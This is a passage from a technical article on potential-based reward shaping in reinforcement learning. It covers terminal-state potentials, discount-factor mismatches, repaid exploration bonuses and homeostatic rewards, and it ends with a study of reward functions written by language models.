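| A softmax policy based on the optimal Q-values | S'-redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| The ranking of gambles between whole runs | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, multiplication by a positive number, and any change to rewards the agent can never reach |
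| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |

Shaping lowers the return of each run by the potential of its starting state, so it is only guaranteed to preserve the ranking of gambles if the starting potentials are equal. If they differ, shaping can reverse the order of two runs that start in different places, but it does not change the ranking of policies.

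The last row lets the designer choose any new value for each state, then set the rewards so that optimal actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it. For instance, in a task that never ends, a reward of 1 for every optimal action and 0 for any other preserves the set of optimal policies. But the designer would already have to know which actions are optimal to use this reward, whereas they can choose a potential without knowing this.

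Potential-based shaping is also safe if the dynamics change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the guarantee for any transition probabilities and any distribution of starting states. S'-redistribution has no such guarantee. If the odds in the example shift from 50–50 to 60–40, an action whose average reward should be 0 gets an average of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the dynamics differ between training and use, redistribution can give the affected actions any average rewards. An agent trained in a simulator with slightly wrong probabilities could therefore be badly misled in the real environment by a reward that was equivalent to the right one in the simulator.

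Preserving only the optimal policies may also not be enough in practice. Suppose the agent at A can also go through E, and the task returns are 2 through C, 0.5 through E and 0 through B. With a bonus of 1 for going through B, C is still the best route, but B now beats E. An agent that fails to find C would then choose the worst route instead of the second best. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, but they left open which reward changes do so. A later proof shows that, for a known task in which the agent can reach every state, the changes that preserve the ranking are potential-based shaping, S'-redistribution, multiplication by a positive number, and combinations of the three.

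## Two exits: how the end of an episode turns shaping into a payment for the final state

Designers usually define a potential with a formula that gives a number to every state, including terminal states. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, which is easy to forget. Grześ gives a small example of the problems this omission can cause.

An agent stands in front of two exits, in a state with potential 0. Exit 1 pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Exit 2 pays 100 and has a potential of 10. All other rewards in the task are zero, so the agent should take exit 2. If the designer adds shaping and leaves the potentials as they are, the two moves earn

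```
exit 1:    0 + γ × 1000
exit 2:  100 + γ × 10
```

Exit 1 earns more when 990γ > 100, that is, when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Designers almost always choose a higher discount factor. With γ = 0.9, exit 1, the wrong exit, earns 900 and the right one earns 109. A very low γ would not make shaping safe either, because other potentials would still reverse the choice.

This example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the agent stays in an exit forever. With γ = 0.9, each further step in exit 1 would have a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1,000 − 1,000 = −100. The discounted sum of this endless series is −1,000 on arrival, or −900 at the start, which exactly cancels the 900. But training software normally stops the episode at the exit, so the agent keeps the 900 without receiving the negative rewards that would cancel it.

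### The term that survives

As in the corridor, the potentials between the first state and the last cancel. An episode of T moves therefore has

```
shaped return = task return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)
```

The agent can influence the middle term, so the designer has, in effect, unintentionally added a reward of Φ(s_T) for the final state.

Setting the potential of the last state to zero removes this term. The last move then gets a large negative shaping reward that offsets the earlier gains if the potential rose during the episode, or a positive one that offsets the losses if the potential fell below zero.

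In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed a different repair, which was to set the shaping reward for the last move to zero. That works in the example above, where the last move is the only one. He later pointed out that it fails if the misleading potentials belong to the states just before the exits. Suppose the agent has to pass through a doorway to reach each exit, and each doorway has the same potential as its exit. With γ = 0.9, the returns from the start are:

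| | Through doorway 1 | Through doorway 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 90 |
| Shaping with no repair | 810 | 98.1 |
| Last shaping reward set to zero | 900 | 99 |
| Last potential set to zero | 0 | 90 |

If the last shaping reward is left out, the sum stops one move earlier and the remaining term is γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)). The agent then keeps the 900 it received for entering doorway 1. If the last potential is set to zero instead, the move from doorway 1 into the exit has a shaping reward of −1,000, which is worth −900 at the start and cancels the 900.

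### When a non-zero end potential is harmless

If γ = 1 and there is only one exit, its potential can be any number C. Every episode that ends there gains the same C, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Several exits are also harmless if they all have the same potential. Grześ confirms this by writing the task as a linear program, in which the probabilities of leaving through each exit add up to 1. The average end potential is then C, however the agent divides its visits among the exits. This requires every policy to reach an exit, since a policy that never reached one would never gain C.

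Having one exit is not enough when γ is below 1, because the agent can still change how soon it collects C. Suppose γ = 0.9, the only exit has a potential of 20, and the agent can either leave in one move or take a three-move route and pick up a coin worth 3 on the first move. The task return is 0 for leaving at once and 3 for the detour. With shaping, leaving at once earns 18 and the detour earns 3 + 0.729 × 20 = 17.58, so the agent leaves the coin behind. (If every episode had the same length, the discount would be the same for all of them and the potential would again be harmless.)

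### Two agents and a bad ending

An end potential can also disturb an agreement between agents. Grześ uses a two-move game in which two agents share all rewards. The first agent opens by choosing between a safe branch and a risky one. On the safe branch, the agents earn 9 whatever they do next. On the risky branch, they earn 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they choose different ones.

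A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Some of the game's equilibria end with 10 and others with 9. No equilibrium ends with −10, because the first agent would do better by taking the safe branch.

If the −10 ending has a potential of M and every other state has a potential of zero, then without discounting that ending is worth M − 10. When M is above 20, neither agent can gain by avoiding it, so reaching it becomes an equilibrium. Choosing the same action for 10 is no longer an equilibrium, because either agent could earn more by switching its second action.

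Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko had earlier proved that potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria of such games, and used this game in their experiments. Their proof holds when play continues forever and γ is below 1. If the game stops after two moves, the proof requires the potential to be zero in all three endings.

### An agent that chooses when to stop

Many agents can end an episode themselves, for instance by declaring a job finished. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the potential scores the state of the job from 0 to 10. After one move the score is 6. The agent can stop there or carry on until the tenth move, when the score will be 9. Leaving out the starting potential, which is the same either way, the surviving term is 0.95 × 6 = 5.70 for stopping and 0.95^10 × 9 = 5.39 for carrying on. The agent therefore quits early unless the task reward favours carrying on by more than 0.31.

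More generally, with positive potentials, k more moves increase the surviving term only if they multiply the potential by more than 1/γ^k. At γ = 0.95, the potential has to grow by more than about 5.3% per move on average. The agent in the example would have continued if the rise from 6 to 9 had taken seven moves instead of nine.

Negative potentials have the opposite effect, since delay shrinks a loss. Subtracting 10 from every score changes no preference about the state of the job, but it changes when the agent wants to stop:

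| Surviving term | Stop after 1 move, score 6 | Idle, then stop after 10 moves, score 6 | Work, then stop after 10 moves, score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 5.70 | 3.59 | 5.39 |
| The same scores minus 10 | −3.80 | −2.39 | −0.60 |
| Last potential set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower scores, the agent gets a higher return by idling for nine moves than by stopping at once. Unless it can reach a score of exactly zero, it gains by delaying the end as long as possible.

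Without discounting, the agent has no reason to hurry or delay, but it can still choose to end the episode when the potential is high. Suppose an agent stacks blocks and the potential is the height of the tower. A carelessly built tower reaches nine blocks and then topples, while a carefully built one stands at seven. If the agent can end the episode just before the first tower falls, it receives a reward of 9. A single reward for the tower's final height would have the same flaw, because the agent would still choose when the tower is measured. The designer could prevent this by measuring at a fixed time, or by waiting to see whether the tower stands.

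### When the clock stops the run

An exit ends the task, but a time limit often ends only the training run. Grześ treats the last state of a run as terminal in either case, so its potential must be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* follows the same rule. The rule is correct if the time limit is part of the task and nothing afterwards matters. The state should then include the time remaining, since the best action may depend on it. If the limit is only there to make training convenient, the right potential depends on how the learner values the state where the run stopped.

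The Q-learning update includes an estimate of all the reward still to come after a move. In a terminal state nothing is still to come, so the learner must count zero. At a time-limit cut-off the task could have continued, so the learner should use its own estimate for the part it did not see, a practice called bootstrapping. Let V(s_T) be the true value, before shaping, of the state where the run stopped. Shaping lowers that value by Φ(s_T), so a learner with accurate estimates gets

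```
  task return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) + γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)]
= task return + γ^T V(s_T) − Φ(s_0)
```

The estimate cancels the surviving term if the designer leaves the last potential unchanged. Also setting that potential to zero would subtract it twice.

The corridor with the charging dock shows the size of the error. With γ = 0.9 and the cell number as the potential, suppose the clock stops the robot as it moves from cell 3 to cell 4, which is worth 6 after shaping. The learner's value for the move depends on two settings:

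| | Potential of cell 4 kept | Potential of cell 4 set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Learner estimates the rest of the task | 6 | 2.4 |
| Learner counts nothing after the cut-off | 0.6 | −3 |

If the robot could have continued, 6 is correct. If the limit really ends the task, the robot has earned no task reward, and −3 is correct, since shaping lowers every value in cell 3 by 3. The value of 0.6 includes an unintended bonus of 3.6 for stopping in cell 4, and the value of 2.4 includes an unintended penalty of 3.6. To avoid both errors, the software has to give the learner the kind of ending that occurred and the state the robot actually reached, not the first state of the next run.

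### A constant reward for every step

Adding the same reward c to every step looks too simple to need a potential. To reproduce it with a constant potential k, we need γk − k = c, so

```
k = c / (γ − 1)
```

At γ = 0.95, a penalty of −1 per step corresponds to a constant potential of k = 20. If the terminal state has a potential of zero, the shaping reward on the last move is −20 instead of −1, which equals the discounted total of a −1 penalty that continues forever. The discounted shaping total is then exactly −20 for every episode, however long it lasts. With a plain penalty of −1 on every move, the total is −8.03 for a ten-move episode and −12.83 for a twenty-move episode, so the agent has a reason to finish sooner.

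The plain penalty is therefore the same as a constant potential with the end term left in, and it can change the optimal policy. A designer who wants the agent to hurry should leave that term in. With γ = 1, a constant potential gives zero reward on every step, so it cannot reproduce a constant reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that earlier work by Hao Sun and colleagues treated constant rewards as a change to the learner's initial values but omitted the correction for terminal states.

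The correction can also cause trouble during training. In one of that paper's grid-world experiments, each step gave a reward of −1, and a constant shift of the potential cancelled this penalty to make the hints clearer. With γ = 0.95 and initial Q-values of zero, the shift subtracted 20 from every potential except the last. This added 20 to the shaping reward for the final move, whether the agent had reached the goal or the episode had been cut off after 250 steps. Some training runs got stuck returning to an ordinary cell where an earlier episode had been cut off. Each run either found the route to the goal very quickly or failed to find it within 250,000 steps. An agent that observes its cell but not the step count cannot tell that the extra reward came from the time limit rather than the cell. This extra reward can also draw an untrained agent to a deadly terminal state. The problem did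 not seem to recur in the paper's tests with neural networks on two control tasks.

### Exploration bonuses that the agent repays

Designers often give agents a bonus for exploring, called intrinsic motivation. The bonus might depend on how rarely the agent has visited a state or how badly a neural network predicts what the agent will see there. Because these bonuses depend on the agent's history, no fixed potential over states can produce them. They can also distract the agent from the task. In one well-known experiment, an agent with a bonus for unpredictable sights stayed to watch a screen of random images.

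*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts these bonuses into potential-based rewards. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. The bonus at step t is then F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1), which is already a discounted difference with −U_t as the potential. The designer doesn't need to know U_t, because the agent receives only F_t. The conversion only has to correct the end of the episode.

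Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) uses a more general condition than a zero end potential. At every step t, the expected value of γ^(T−t) Φ_T − Φ_t must not depend on the action the agent takes at that step. PBIM meets this condition by giving the bonuses normally and subtracting them all on the last move, with each one scaled up to offset the discounting since it was given. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 on each of the first three moves, it subtracts 1/0.729 + 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 3.72, on a fourth and final move. Discounted to the start of the episode, that subtraction is worth 2.71, equal to the three bonuses combined.

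At any point in the episode, the agent can no longer change the bonuses it has already earned, and later deductions will cancel any it has yet to earn. Its next action therefore cannot change the total bonus, provided that no bonus depends on later actions. This condition excludes some bonuses, such as those for keeping many future options open.

The bonuses are deliberately subtracted at the end of the episode, because an agent that lost each bonus immediately would have no reason to explore. With the delay, the agent may take a long time to learn that exploring earns no net reward. However, it may first learn that late states are bad, because the deduction happens there. A normalized version subtracts the running average from each bonus, so that the final deduction is about zero on average.

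*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the longer study by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), adds versions that take back each bonus after a fixed number of steps. It tests both kinds on DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The exploration bonus is α divided by the number of visits to the current cell, with separate counts for when the agent is carrying the key and when it isn't.

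In the mildest setting (α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99), standing still for a step on a newly visited cell earns 0.0025 and can cost up to 0.01 by delaying the goal. In the strongest (α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995), it earns 0.0125 and costs at most 0.005, so the agent gains by dawdling. The table gives the training steps, in millions, before the agent reached the goal reliably, and its average episode length afterwards, with the normalized versions of the repaid bonuses:

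| Bonus | Mild: steps | Mild: length | Strong: steps | Strong: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 35.9 | Not within 10 | 634.8 |
| Plain | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after ten steps | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |

In the strong setting, both repaid bonuses led to faster learning and shorter routes than the plain bonus. The agent that repaid at the end took about 13 more steps than the one that repaid after ten steps. Both bonuses are guaranteed to leave the optimum unchanged, but the guarantee doesn't cover how close training will get to it. Without normalization, the agent that repaid at the end never learned to reach the goal reliably in this setting. The reported spreads are across 16 parallel processes, not repeated training runs, so luck may account for some of the differences in speed.

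Both studies also included a task that needs no bonus, walking along a cliff edge to a goal. In the first study, an agent with a plain novelty bonus failed to reach the goal, while one with the normalized repaid bonus did as well as an agent with no bonus. In the longer study, the agent with no bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes. The agent with the plain bonus took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards and still settled on a suboptimal policy.

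The method did not scale to long episodes. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards are very rare. Agents whose bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode never scored, because the amount subtracted for each bonus grew exponentially with the time since the agent received it. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a thousand-step episode leads to a subtraction of about 23,000 at the end. Subtracting each bonus after one step worked better, but agents still scored lower than they did with the plain bonus.

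The replacement method changes a bonus only when it would make a worse action look better than the agent's current behaviour, or a better one look worse. Agents can therefore keep some of their bonuses, which no potential-based method allows. One variant, which phases in these changes during training, scored higher than the plain bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). However, the method relies on the agent's estimates of which actions are better, and those estimates are poor early in training.

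### Leaving the end potential in on purpose

Grześ allows non-zero end potentials in one case, the learning algorithm R-max. R-max builds a model of its environment and treats any state it has not explored enough as having the highest possible value. A planned route stops at the first such state, which acts as an exit. If those states had a potential of zero, shaping would have no effect on where the agent explores. Grześ therefore gives them potentials of zero or more, with higher values for more promising states, and proves that this preserves the optimism R-max depends on. True terminal states still need a potential of zero once the agent has explored them enough.

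Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, go further and give up the guarantee for the task they train on. Their agent first solves a coarse version of the problem, such as a map where each room is a single state. It then uses each room's value as the potential for every cell in that room.

They argue that zero end potentials waste information. When only the goal earns a reward, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, −Φ(s_0), whether the agent stopped near the goal or far from it. The agent still receives shaping rewards along the way, but it loses any gain from them when the episode ends. If the end potential is kept, an agent that stops closer to the goal earns more, which gives it partial credit for an unfinished task.

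The best policy for the shaped reward may not be the best for the original task, so the method trains two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. The other learns from the original rewards alone and supplies the final policy. This second learner still converges to the optimal policy if it uses an off-policy method, which can learn about one policy from actions chosen by another, and if the first learner keeps trying every action with some probability.

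The temptation is also weaker in their task than in the two-exit example. The goal has a potential of zero, because no reward can follow it, and no other state has a potential above 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so waiting in a neighboring state until time runs out is always worth less.

Cipollone and colleagues compared the two treatments on a grid of eight rooms, using the same potential for both. The agent that kept its end potential learned noticeably faster. They also gave the agent maps showing passages that did not exist. The agent learned more slowly as the maps got worse, but it still found the right policy.

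## A gain that is made and then undone: plain differences under discounting

An agent that raises the potential by 10 and then lets it fall by 10 has made no progress. Without discounting, its plain difference rewards add up to zero. With discounting, the fall counts for less than the rise because it comes later, so the total is slightly positive. If the agent can repeat the rise and fall, the total grows with each repetition.

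Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts at a potential of 0. It can settle in a state with a potential of 4. It can also climb to a state with a potential of 10, but it always drops back to 0 on the next step and has to climb again.

With plain difference rewards, settling earns 4 on the first move and nothing after that. Each climb earns 10 and each drop costs 10, but the drop comes one step later, so it counts for only 9. A round trip therefore earns 1, discounted to its first step. Since a round trip takes two steps, repeating it for ever earns

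```
1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26
```

With discounted difference rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, moving from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 4 and staying there gives a reward of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 on the first move and 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 on every later move. The later rewards have a discounted total of −3.6, which cancels the first. Climbing from potential 0 to 10 gives a reward of 9. Dropping back on the next move gives a reward of −10, which is discounted to −9, so the round trip has a total reward of zero.

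| | Settle at 4 for ever | Climb and drop for 20 steps, ending at 0 | Climb and drop for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference reward | 4 | 4.62 | 5.26 |
| Discounted difference reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on plain differences would keep climbing and dropping, even if a 20-step episode left it back at 0. A single reward for the final state would favour settling. The discounted difference reward also ranks these two episodes correctly if the designer keeps the final state's potential. Settling then gives a total reward of 0.9^20 × 4 = 0.49 over 20 steps, compared with 0 for climbing and dropping. The episodes must be the same length, because a discounted end potential can distort the choice of when to stop.

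Penalizing drops still removes most of the problem. With a one-sided bonus, like the one that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles, an agent that climbed and dropped forever would earn 52.6, ten times what it would earn with the plain difference.

Raising γ makes each round trip earn less, but the agent can make up for that with more trips. At γ = 0.99, a round trip earns 0.1, and 20 steps of climbing and dropping earn only 0.92. After 160 steps, the total passes the 4 that settling earns. A designer who tested this reward in 100-step episodes would see the agent settle, and might be surprised when it kept climbing and dropping in longer ones.

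### The payment left over at each step

To find out where the profit comes from, let the learner discount by g and let the shaping reward use a factor h, so that each move earns hΦ(s') − Φ(s). Plain differences have h = 1. Add and subtract gΦ(s'):

```
hΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [gΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (h − g)Φ(s')
```

The part in brackets is the discounted difference that matches the learner, so it telescopes as usual. The other part is a residual per-step payment, proportional to the potential of the state the agent has just entered. Over T moves, the total is

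```
g^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)
  + (h − g) × [Φ(s_1) + gΦ(s_2) + ... + g^(T−1) Φ(s_T)]
```

In the example, h − g is 0.1. The agent that settles is at a potential of 4 on every step, so its discounted sum is 40, and multiplying by h − g gives 4. The agent that climbs and drops alternates between potentials of 10 and 0, starting at 10, so its discounted sum is 52.6, and multiplying by h − g gives 5.26.

Plain differences under discounting thus reward the agent for time spent at high potential, and the movement itself earns nothing extra. If the agent could stay at 10, it would, because staying there forever earns a total of 10.

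For plain differences in a task that never ends, the return is a weighted average of the potentials the agent visits, minus the potential it started from. The weights are 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ^2 and so on, which add up to 1. Earlier visits get more weight, so an agent that repeatedly climbs and drops earns a little more than 5, the ordinary average of 10 and 0. The same holds for an episode that ends if we treat the agent as staying in its last state forever, since staying and stopping both earn nothing more.

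A mismatch can also arise by accident. Suppose the shaping code uses 0.99, and the designer later raises the learner's discount factor to 0.999 without changing the shaping code. The difference h − g is only −0.009, but the learner now gives weight to rewards a thousand steps away. Holding a potential of k for ever is worth

```
k × (h − g) / (1 − g)
```

For k = 4 this comes to −36. The agent would do better to stay at 0 than to move to the better state, unless the task reward made up the difference. The designer can avoid this error by having the learner and the shaping code read the discount factor from the same setting.

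### Leaving out the discounting when adding up

The opposite mismatch occurs when the shaping reward includes the discount factor but the designer adds up the rewards without discounting. Then g = 1 and h is below 1, so the residual payment is negative at positive potentials. With h = 0.9, the totals for 20 steps are:

| Behaviour | Potentials from 0 to 10 | The same potentials minus 10 |
|---|---|---|
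| Stay at the start | 0 | 20 |
| Settle in the state 4 above the start | −4 | 16 |
| Climb and drop | −10 | 10 |

Doing nothing has the highest total in both columns. With positive potentials, the agent loses reward for each step in a good state. With negative potentials, it earns reward for each step in a bad state, and staying at the start, the worst state, earns 1 per step. The shift adds 20 to every total, so it does not change the ranking of episodes of equal length. If the length can vary, positive potentials favour short episodes and negative potentials favour long ones.

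Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the size of this effect for their navigation agents. Their potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, γ is 0.99, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps. An agent that turns on the spot at the start receives 0.01 per step, or 3.24 by the time limit. In a successful run of 20 steps, the per-step term adds only about 0.1. Adding 1 for the progress made and 0.94 from the task itself brings the total to about 2.0, still less than the idle run's 3.24. With discounting, the successful run has the higher total, about 1.8 compared with 0.96. A designer who trains with discounting but plots undiscounted totals, as is common, should therefore leave the shaping reward out of the plot.

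### Tasks without an end

Some tasks, such as keeping a building comfortably heated, have no final state to reward. In such a task, matching discounted differences add up to −Φ(s_0) if the potential is bounded, as Bahrpeyma notes, so on their own they give the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another. Plain differences do give it a reason, because they reward a higher weighted average of the potentials it visits.

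As γ approaches 1, the weights spread over a longer time, and the weighted average approaches the long-run average potential, if one exists. For the agent that climbs and drops, the weighted average is 10/(1 + γ), which is 5.26 at γ = 0.9, 5.03 at γ = 0.99 and 5 in the limit. If the agent could settle at a potential of 5.1 instead of 4, it would climb and drop at γ = 0.9 but settle at γ = 0.99.

A high average potential may be what the designer wants. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) uses plain differences to explain why animals find food or warmth rewarding. It describes the body's internal state by variables such as temperature and glucose level, and measures that state's distance from an ideal setpoint. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces this distance, so the potential is minus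 the distance.

They prove that when γ is below 1, the behaviour that maximises the discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of the distances. The formula above gives the same result, since the average potential is highest when the average distance is lowest. When γ = 1, only the first and last states affect the total reward. An animal could then let its temperature drift dangerously far from the setpoint without losing any reward, as long as it recovered in the end.

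Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk in the hills between a fixed drop-off point and a fixed pick-up point, where the walker wants to spend the hour as low down as possible. If descending is rewarding, climbing is punishing and later steps count for less, the best plan is to go down at once and stay at the bottom until it is time to leave. If all steps count equally, every route has the same total. (They say that the summed height then depends only on the two end points, but this is true only of the summed changes in height.)

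They conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. But this conclusion depends on rewarding changes in the distance from the setpoint. An animal penalized at every moment in proportion to its current distance would have a reason to recover quickly even without discounting.

They also say that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The match is looser in the hyperbolic case. Each distance appears in two successive rewards with opposite signs, so its weight is the drop from the first reward's weight to the second's. These drops are proportional to the weights only with exponential discounting. With hyperbolic discounting, they are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which shrink much faster than the weights themselves. The animal would still prefer to be near the setpoint,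 but it would care less about later distances than about later rewards.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal on this kind of reward. The animal has two nutrient levels, each with a setpoint of zero, and walks around an enclosure eating two kinds of food. At each step, its reward is 100 times the reduction in its squared distance from the setpoint, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its joints. It dies if either nutrient goes above 1 or below −1; otherwise the episode lasts 60,000 steps.

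In the simplest version, each nutrient falls by 0.00015 per step and a ball of food adds 0.1, enough for about 670 steps. With discounting, the animal does better by staying near the setpoint throughout than by going hungry and eating well only at the end. Yoshida and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reward kept agents near their setpoints. They kept the same reward in their own simulations and, by changing the simulated metabolism, reproduced three patterns that biologists have described in animals on unbalanced diets.

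A designer can also drop discounting in an endless task and judge the agent by its average reward per step. Plain differences of a bounded potential then average zero under every policy, because their total cannot exceed the range of the potential while the number of steps keeps growing. The designer can safely add them to a task reward, but on their own they give all policies the same score. In this setting, including a factor h below 1 is the mistake. With h = 0.9, the average shaping reward would be −0.4 per step for settling at 4 and −0.5 for climbing and dropping.

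*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies shaping under the average-reward criterion and proves a limit on how much it can help or hurt. Under mild conditions, shaping can at most double or halve the maximum expected hitting cost, which measures how much reward an agent must give up, in the worst case, to get from one state to another.

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) uses potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. The designer writes advice as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what should always or eventually happen, and the method turns the formula into a potential. This shaping lowers the values of different actions by different amounts, so the action with the highest shaped value may be the wrong one. The agent therefore adds the potential back to its learned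 values before choosing an action, and can then recover the optimal policy for the original task even if that policy violates the advice.

### Running forward

Simulated running tasks use plain differences as the task reward itself. In *Half Cheetah*, a standard task documented by the Farama Foundation, a two-dimensional robot has to run to the right as fast as possible. Its reward at each step is its forward displacement divided by the time between actions (0.05 seconds), minus a small penalty for using its joints. The displacement term is negative when the robot moves backward. The task has no terminal state, and the software cuts the episode off after 1,000 steps by default.

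Dividing by 0.05 is the same as multiplying by 20, so the forward reward is the plain difference of a potential equal to 20 times the robot's position. Without discounting, the forward rewards in an episode add up to 20 times the net distance covered. A total of 2,000 means that after 50 simulated seconds the robot was 100 metres ahead of where it began.

Unlike the potentials in the earlier examples, this one has no upper limit. The robot can repeat the same stride indefinitely and earn a reward each time, because each stride leaves it farther along the track and it never has to give up its position to gain more. Its average reward per step is therefore its average speed instead of zero. By default, the robot's observations leave out its position, so two strides look the same to it.

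Adding the discount correction here would ruin the task. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the robot runs at 2 metres per second, or 0.1 metres per step. Leaving out the factor of 20, a discounted difference reward at position x would be

```
0.99 × (x + 0.1) − x = 0.099 − 0.01x
```

The reward would turn negative after about 10 metres, even though the robot was still running at the same speed. Over an endless run, every policy's rewards would add up to the negative of the starting position, even if the robot just lay still. The robot also couldn't tell from its observations why its reward was falling. The correction makes sense for hints added to a task reward, but here the displacement is the task reward.

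Discounting still affects which runs the reward favours. Suppose one robot runs at 2 metres per second for the whole 50 seconds and covers 100 metres, while another sprints at 3.2 metres per second for 5 seconds, covers 16 metres, then lands on its back and stays there. At γ = 0.99, the sprint has a higher discounted forward return than the steady run, 203 compared with 200. A designer who cares about the distance after 50 seconds would need a discount factor closer to 1.

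### Rewards written by a language model

Designers increasingly ask language models to write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how such rewards fail. They note that their generated rewards lack the discount correction and may include other terms, such as penalties for standing still, so the rewards are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. They do not attribute the failures they found to discounting.

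In their main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a description of a task and wrote a reward function as a short computer program. An agent then trained on that reward with PPO, a widely used learning method, at γ = 0.99. There were 13 tasks: nine grid worlds, two tasks of reaching with a robot arm, and two running tasks. In one condition, the model wrote the reward once. In another, it could revise its program up to three times after short trial runs, with feedback on the agent's performance and on likely faults. The table gives success rates on four of the grid worlds, averaged over ten training runs:

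| Task | Task reward only | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The generated rewards helped greatly when the agent rarely succeeded without them and the task had clear stages, such as picking up a key. They made the average result worse on LavaGap and FourRooms. Results also varied widely between runs. On the larger DoorKey grid, the success rates for rewards written once had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, mostly because some programs were much better than others.

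Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the programs. One was misreading the task's interface, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. The other was what they call reward flooding, in which small rewards for routine steps outweigh the reward for finishing. One DoorKey program gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Occasionally, the added rewards were too small to help.

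The flooding would have occurred with or without discount correction, because a reward for every forward step can't be written as a change in a potential that depends on the agent's situation in the room. An agent that moved forward on every step forever would earn a discounted total of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal in DoorKey earns at most 1.

The missing correction would have mattered much less in another DoorKey program, which gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. These are plain differences of a potential that rises from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.45, so the residual reward is at most 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045 per step. The program had a more serious fault, a bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key, and the agent succeeded 29% of the time in the trial run. The model replaced that bonus with a reward for getting farther across the grid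 than before, and the trial success rate rose to 67%. After two more revisions, the agent reached 99% in full training.

The contribution of the feedback itself is less clear. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the performance figures and removed all mention of common faults, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. A fixed list of common faults, without a diagnosis of the current program, brought it back to 87.6% and 70.7%. They then gave Haiku and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the full interface description and the list of faults from the start, and compared each model's first programs with its revised ones on both tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from better instructions.

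On the running tasks, the automatic diagnosis did harm because it warned of reward hacking whenever the agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. These tasks have no success condition, so the warning appeared in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced this test with one that tracked whether returns were rising or falling. The false warnings stopped, but the revised rewards still did no better than rewards that were never revised. On Hopper, a one-legged running task, agents with the revised rewards averaged a return of 472 after 1,000 full training episodes, while agents that kept the standard reward averaged 882 after 1,600 episodes.

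## A navigation agent with a limited view: what shaping changes in training when the optimum stays the same

Even when shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, it changes the reward for almost every step, and an agent learns from those steps long before it finds a good policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effect on training in 160 runs on two small grid worlds. They registered their main comparisons and statistical tests before starting, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

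### Two distances on the same map

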